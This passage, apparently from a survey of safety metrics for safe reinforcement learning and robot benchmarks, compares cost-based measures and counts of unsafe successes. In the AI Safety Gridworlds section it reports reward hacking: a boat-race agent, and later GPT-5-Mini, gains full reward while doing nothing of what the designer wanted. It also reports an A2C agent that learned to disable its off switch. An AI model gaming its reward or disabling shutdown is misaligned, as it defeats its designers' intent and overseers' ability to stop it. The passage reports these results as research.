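| | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.40 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but CPO has much shorter unsafe stretches late in training. CPO's final policy still breaks the limit, while WCSAC's incurs almost no cost. On PointCircle, SAC-Lagrangian has about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian and more than twice the final cost, but its EMCC is lower in every third of training.

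The PointCircle result may partly reflect how the algorithms collect data. TRPO-Lagrangian collects 20 episodes per rollout there and SAC-Lagrangian collects one, and the highest of 20 fractions tends to be larger than a single fraction. Suppose one episode in 50 has an unsafe stretch lasting half its length and the others have none. With one episode per rollout, the worst tenth of rollouts averages 0.1. With 20 episodes per rollout, a third of the rollouts contain an unsafe episode, so the worst tenth averages 0.5 for the same behaviour. On Circle2D, CPO collects ten episodes per rollout, which tends to raise its EMCC, so its low EMCC there is more convincing.

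A low EMCC can also come from a consistently unsafe policy. On Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learns to cross the forbidden zone by a short path. Its final cost is 9 against a limit of 5, but nine steps in a row are only 18% of a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows when the cost stays above the limit.

EMCC counts unsafe steps but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. In a 50-step episode, a single crash with a cost of 20 scores 0.02, the same as a single graze with a cost of 1. Severity scores for robot arms account for this harm. EMCC can also depend more on the spacing of violations than on their number. If each delivery trip counts as a step, policy B can alternate short and long trips and score 0.1, while the best safe policy scores 0.2 if it makes its two short trips in a row. EMCC is therefore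 better suited to harms that build up without a pause, such as overheating, than to collisions.

### The violation-depth profile

The *violation-depth profile* of Milosevic and colleagues is a curve. For every amount of cost b, it gives the expected discounted time during which the cost accumulated so far is at least b:

Ω(b) = expected sum over steps t of γ^t × (1 if G_t ≥ b, otherwise 0)

G_t is the cost accumulated up to step t, and γ is the discount factor. The area under the curve, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected discounted cost. In a simplified profile that uses only the accumulated cost at the end of the episode, the steady policy's curve has height 1 up to a cost of 2, and the erratic policy's curve has height 0.1 up to a cost of 20. The curves have different shapes, but the area under each is 2.

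Milosevic and colleagues use the profile to check a shortcut in their training method, not to rank agents. After a step with cost c, the method multiplies that step's reward and all later rewards by e^(−λc), as if this were the agent's probability of surviving the step. It therefore tracks survival instead of total cost. With λ = 0.5, the steady policy has a 37% chance of surviving an episode and the erratic one has a 90% chance, although their average costs are equal. However, survival does determine expected cost if the profile decays exponentially from a height of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in their experiments.

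Profiles were measured on eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, using agents trained without a constraint. The last two columns would be equal if the condition held exactly.

| Task | Fitted starting height | Discounted cost | Cost implied by the decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity | 80.8 | 80.1 | 96.5 |
| Ant velocity | 76.9 | 38.4 | 51.6 |
| CarButton | 20.8 | 10.6 | 37.7 |

The first two tasks come closest to meeting the condition, and both versions of the method stayed well within the cost limit of 25 on them. On CarButton, both had costs above 300. On PointGoal, PointPush and Humanoid, the unconstrained agents had violations in at most 18% of episodes, too few for a clear result. One version still met the limit on PointGoal after longer training, so the method can meet the limit even on a task that fits the condition poorly.

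### The case against more numbers

With more measures, one method is less likely to be best on all of them, and authors have more results to choose from. Under the limit of 2, policy B can be compared with a delivery robot that makes ten short trips in one episode out of five and ten long trips in the others.

| | Policy B | Ten short trips in one episode out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5 | 2 |
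| Violation rate | 100% | 20% |
| Violation magnitude | 3 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst half | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 5 | 10 |

An author could favour B by reporting the magnitude and the worst tenth, or the other robot by reporting the rate and the worst half. Published summaries can be similarly selective. Zhang and colleagues advertise reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in magnitude and 67% in average cost. In their PPO results above, ADRC reduces the violation rate by only 18% to 54% compared with the ordinary Lagrangian method.

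Reporting only average cost is still selective, because average cost is one of several possible measures. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) says that constraints on expected cost have the advantage of mathematical simplicity, since the standard equations for long-run reward also work for cost, but that they make worst-case failures hard to prevent. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism and compares methods by their probability of violation. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) introduces a method that constrains CVaR, a measure of tail risk, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its *Safety-Gymnasium* tables report average cost instead.

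A limit on expected cost therefore doesn't fully define safety, and a ranking based on it can be clear only because it ignores the worst episodes. Researchers can reduce the risk of selective reporting by choosing the measure, the limit and the tail share before they run the experiment. They can also publish the cost of every evaluation episode, so that readers can calculate the violation rate, the magnitude and CVaR for any limit or tail share. Readers need the cost of every step to calculate EMCC and the violation-depth profile.

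None of these measures needs a known optimum, but each requires other choices.

| Measure | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Cost limit |
| Violation magnitude | Cost limit, and which episodes to average over |
| CVaR | Tail share, and a limit if the result is to be pass or fail |
| EMCC | Tail share, rollout size and division of training |
| Violation-depth profile | Discount factor |

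All of them leave out reward, so a delivery robot that never moves gets a perfect result on every one.

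## Counting successes that were unsafe

Evaluators can measure safety and task performance together by checking each episode for both success and harm, then counting the episodes that had both.

### A performance function hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents an early benchmark that scores the same behaviour twice. Its worlds are grids of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learns from a visible *reward function*. A *performance function*, which the agent never observes, measures how well it does what the designer wanted, including safety.

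In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. On the direct route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still move it back. The performance function equals the reward, minus 10 if the box ends up in a corner or 5 if it ends up against a wall. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the longer one takes seven.

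| Behaviour | Visible return | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, box in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Detour, box still movable | 43 | 43 |
| Never reaching the goal in 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

The safe agent's detour earns 96% of the highest return, so a reader who sees only the reward would think that agent slightly worse. But the detour scores highest on the performance function, 8 points above the direct route. An idle agent scores lowest on both functions, so neither favours doing nothing.

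The gap is wider in the boat race, where the agent should sail clockwise around a track and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can instead step on and off one arrow tile, which earns 150 points from arrows in 100 steps, and Leike and colleagues note that this gives the same reward as sailing around the track. The performance function counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so an agent that steps on and off the tile gets full reward with a performance of about zero.

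Two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps in each world. In four worlds, including these two, both agents earned high rewards but performed poorly on the hidden function. The paper plots these results against the highest possible return and performance, which are easy to find in such small worlds, but gives few numbers in the text. In a fifth world, A2C learned to disable its off switch, which made a difference of only 4 points in the plots. Rainbow did not learn to disable it. The averages also leave out the worst quarter of the training runs, so they overstate how well both agents did.

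The boat race shows that an agent can earn the highest reward and fail completely at what the designer wanted. Because the designers built the loophole on purpose, it is little evidence of how often this happens. DeepMind (2017) called the results unsurprising, since neither agent was designed to solve these problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the same worlds, again reports both functions, and shows GPT-5-Mini exploiting the boat race.

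The performance function also depends on judgement. If the detour took 16 steps, it would score 34, and the direct route would score higher even with the box in the corner. In another environment, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random. Leike and colleagues use the same function for reward and performance there, while *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 points from the performance, so the same run can get two different performance scores.

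### Why two rates do not give the third

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how common unsafe success is on ordinary tasks by adding safety checks to two existing robot benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365. Both benchmarks originally recorded only whether the robot finished before a time limit. LIBERO has 40 tabletop tasks, and the part of RoboCasa-365 used in the paper has 18 kinds of kitchen task. The paper tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

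The checks cover eight kinds of harm. For example, a contact force must stay below 200 newtons, a bystander object must not move by 5 mm, and a carried object must not tilt by 15 degrees. A check applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt rule does not apply when the task is to slide a wine bottle into a rack. A run is safe if it breaks none of the rules that apply. Fan and colleagues report four numbers:

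- The *success rate* is the share of runs that complete the task.
- The *safety rate* is the share of runs that break no rule.
- The *success-but-unsafe rate* is the share of all runs that complete the task and break at least one rule.
- The *violation severity index* (VSI) is the average depth of each run's worst violation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The success-but-unsafe rate does not follow from the success and safety rates. Suppose two robots each make 100 runs.

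| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 80 | 70 |
| Unsafe successes | 10 | 20 |
| Safe failures | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe failures | 10 | 0 |
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Safety rate | 80% | 80% |

Both robots succeed in 90 runs and are safe in 80, but Robot 2 has twice as many unsafe successes. The success and safety rates give only a range for the success-but-unsafe rate. It is at least the success rate minus the safety rate, and at most the smaller of the success rate and the share of runs that are unsafe.

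These limits are narrow for a robot that nearly always succeeds. VLA-Adapter has 97.6% success and 82.0% safety on LIBERO, so its success-but-unsafe rate must be between 15.6% and 18.0%. The model π0 has 32.4% success and 44.1% safety on the kitchen tasks, so its rate could be anything from 0% to 32.4%. Reporting the joint rate therefore matters most for robots that often fail.

### Results by model

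The next table shows some of the 27 model-benchmark combinations that Fan and colleagues tested. The safe-success column is the success rate minus the success-but-unsafe rate.

| Benchmark | Model | Success | Safety | Success but unsafe | Safe success | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% | 0.174 |
| | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% | 0.169 |
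| | π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% | 0.104 |
| | MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% | 80.4% | 0.107 |
| RoboCasa-365 | π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 0.318 |
| | π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 0.195 |
| | GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 20.9% | 0.268 |
| | RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 0.222 |
| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 0.233 |

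Unsafe success is common on both benchmarks. All fifteen models with more than 90% success on LIBERO still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe.

On its own, the success-but-unsafe rate can make a poor robot look good, because a robot that never succeeds has a rate of zero. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest success-but-unsafe rate on LIBERO and π0 has the lowest on RoboCasa-365, but each also has the lowest success rate on its benchmark.

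Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows the reverse. It has the highest success-but-unsafe rate of the nine models on RoboCasa-365 and ranks only sixth in safety, but it also completes the most tasks safely. Fan and colleagues write that "higher success does not buy safety", and the safety rates support this. But Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate is 38.8 percentage points higher than GigaWorld-Policy-0.1's, and slightly more than half of those extra successes are safe. Whether that makes it the better model depends on how much harm an unsafe success does.

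### A force of 201 newtons and one of 500

With a limit of 200 newtons, a successful run with a peak force of 201 counts as unsafe, and so does one with a peak of 500. The safety rate and the success-but-unsafe rate treat them alike. The VSI separates them by dividing the excess over the limit by a fixed range and capping the result at 1:

depth = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit))

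For contact forces, the severe level is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons therefore has a depth of 1/200 = 0.005, and a force of 500 newtons reaches the cap. Each run gets the depth of its worst violation, safe runs get 0, and the VSI is the average over all runs.

The cap also means that impacts of 400 and 4,000 newtons both score 1. So does moving a bystander object by 10 mm, because that is the severe level for displacement. Fan and colleagues say that equal depths do not mean equal harm. As with the measures for cumulative cost, an average can hide how the violations are spread across runs. A robot with one 500-newton impact in 100 runs has a VSI of 0.01, and so does one that reaches 202 newtons in every run.

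Contact between parts of the robot's own arm always has a depth of 1, however light it is. The arm touched itself in about 7% of OpenVLA-7B's LIBERO runs, which accounts for about 0.07 of the model's VSI of 0.174. The high VSI is therefore weak evidence that OpenVLA-7B hits objects harder than other models do.

The safety rates depend heavily on the chosen limits, as Fan and colleagues found by scoring the same runs under other force limits.

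| Force limit | Average safety rate, LIBERO | Average safety rate, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 newtons | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 newtons | 87.0% | 76.8% |

They report that the order of the models mostly stays the same under moderate changes to the limits, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same order). Excluding the many comparisons in which the change had no effect, the correlation is 0.75. With the force limit at 500 newtons, the model that had been safest was overtaken or tied in all four LIBERO suites and on RoboCasa-365.

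The forces are uncertain because the simulator calculates contacts only once per step. On LIBERO, half of the violating runs never exceeded the limit for more than one control step (0.05 seconds) in a row. Counting only forces that stay above the limit for at least two steps removes 64% of the force violations there, but between 10% and 22% of the runs by the fifteen most successful models remain unsafe. In a small trial with a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. Simulator errors may therefore change the rates, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between success and safety.

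### Violations per opportunity

Some harms depend on the order of events and may leave no trace in the final state of the scene. For example, a robot may touch a clean bowl, but not after handling raw meat. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks such *temporal properties* with ten rule templates in eight categories. One template requires a robot to hold a grasped object steadily until releasing it. Another requires every released object to come to rest.

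A robot that gives up early has few chances to break these rules. Huang and colleagues therefore use *exposure normalisation*, which divides the number of violations by the number of *triggered events*, the occasions on which a rule comes into force, such as the start of a grasp. For example, a robot that grasps 100 objects and drops 5 has more violations than one that stalls in most runs, grasps 20 and drops 2, but its violation rate is lower (5% against 10%).

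Such a reversal did not happen among the models tested. Huang and colleagues compared seven models on LIBERO and five on the 50 tasks of RoboCasa365. On both benchmarks, violations per triggered event gave the same ranking as the simple share of runs with a violation. Normalisation still affected the explanation of the results:

- On RoboCasa365, the share of unsafe runs rises from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest, while violations per triggered event rise only from about 0.03 to 0.075. Part of the increase in unsafe runs therefore comes from having more opportunities to go wrong.
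- Among three differently trained versions of GR00T N1.5, success rose from 17.8% to 54.7% and periods of violation fell by 26%. Triggered events also fell by 26%, so the rate per event barely changed.

Dividing by exposure can also make a clumsy robot look safer than it is, because failed attempts add to the number of events being divided by. Suppose one robot needs ten grasps to move a cup and drops it once, while another moves ten cups with one grasp each and drops one of them. Both have a rate of 0.1 drops per grasp, but the first drops a cup in every task and the second in one task out of ten. Huang and colleagues found that failed runs triggered more events in total, through retries and accidental contacts, but covered fewer of the rules. They also report *coverage*, the share of a task's rules that a run triggers compared with human demonstrations, which helps identify robots that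 stall early.

The paper also reports task success alongside these rates. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, but every model also broke rules in some successful runs. On LIBERO, models with higher success had fewer violations per event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, which is not statistically significant with five models, so there is little evidence for the claim that the most capable models are less safe there.

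The LIBERO result also depends on the rules. Both teams tested versions of OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos Policy on LIBERO. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, the five models' safety rates all fall between 77.1% and 78.4%, although their success rates range from 69.4% to 97.1%.

Another experiment shows why none of these rates should be reported alone. When Huang and colleagues added a long safety instruction to a robot's prompt, success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, and the share of runs with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%. By the limits given earlier, the success-but-unsafe rate must have fallen from at least 15.7% to at most 6.9%. It more than halved mainly because the robot finished hardly any tasks.

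### A scale that needs no optimal policy

Task success has a natural scale, from 0% when the robot completes no runs to 100% when it completes all of them. Defining these endpoints doesn't require training an unconstrained agent or finding the best recorded run, and adding a constant to the reward or doubling it doesn't change the success rate. The average over tasks is also easy to interpret as the chance of success on a task picked at random. When reward and cost are reported in separate columns, as in Safety Gym, the reward column still needs a reference return.

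However, a safe-success rate of 100% may be impossible. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. If no robot can do this task safely, the highest possible average safe-success rate over the 18 kitchen tasks is 17/18, or 94%. Fan and colleagues caution that the result does not prove that the violations are unavoidable. The constrained optimum is therefore unknown, as it was for returns. Here it means the highest safe-success rate that any robot can reach.

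Further training can show that a model has room to improve even when its success rate is near 100%. On one LIBERO suite, π0.5 succeeded in 99.5% of runs, but only 85.0% of runs were both successful and safe. Fan and colleagues trained it on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. Safe success rose to about 90.5% on average over three training runs, and to 94.5% in the best of them, so at least some of the original violations were avoidable.

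This scale is simple, but it ignores differences between successful runs and between failed ones. Suppose a run counts as successful if the delivery robot completes all ten trips, and as safe if the run's cost is at most 2.

| Policy | Return | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 long trips | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 short, 8 long | 68 | 100% | 100% |
| B: 5 short, 5 long | 80 | 100% | 0% |
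| 9 long, stands still once | 54 | 0% | 0% |
| Never moves | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Safe success ranks A above B, which no percentage of reward did. But it gives A the same score as the best safe policy, which hides any difference in speed or quality that explains A's missing 8 points. It also gives no credit for partial progress, so a robot that completes nine trips scores the same as one that never moves. The result depends on the time limit too, since a slow robot may fail under a short limit and succeed under a longer one.

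Some tasks have no clear end. A simulated runner can always run further, and a power station has to keep supplying electricity. Evaluators can still define success by a threshold, but choosing the threshold brings back the problem of the upper reference. Suppose a lap in the boat race takes eight steps, so twelve laps fit into an episode. If one lap counts as success, a boat that sails one lap scores the same as one that sails twelve. To set the threshold at the best possible performance, evaluators would first have to work out that twelve laps are possible.
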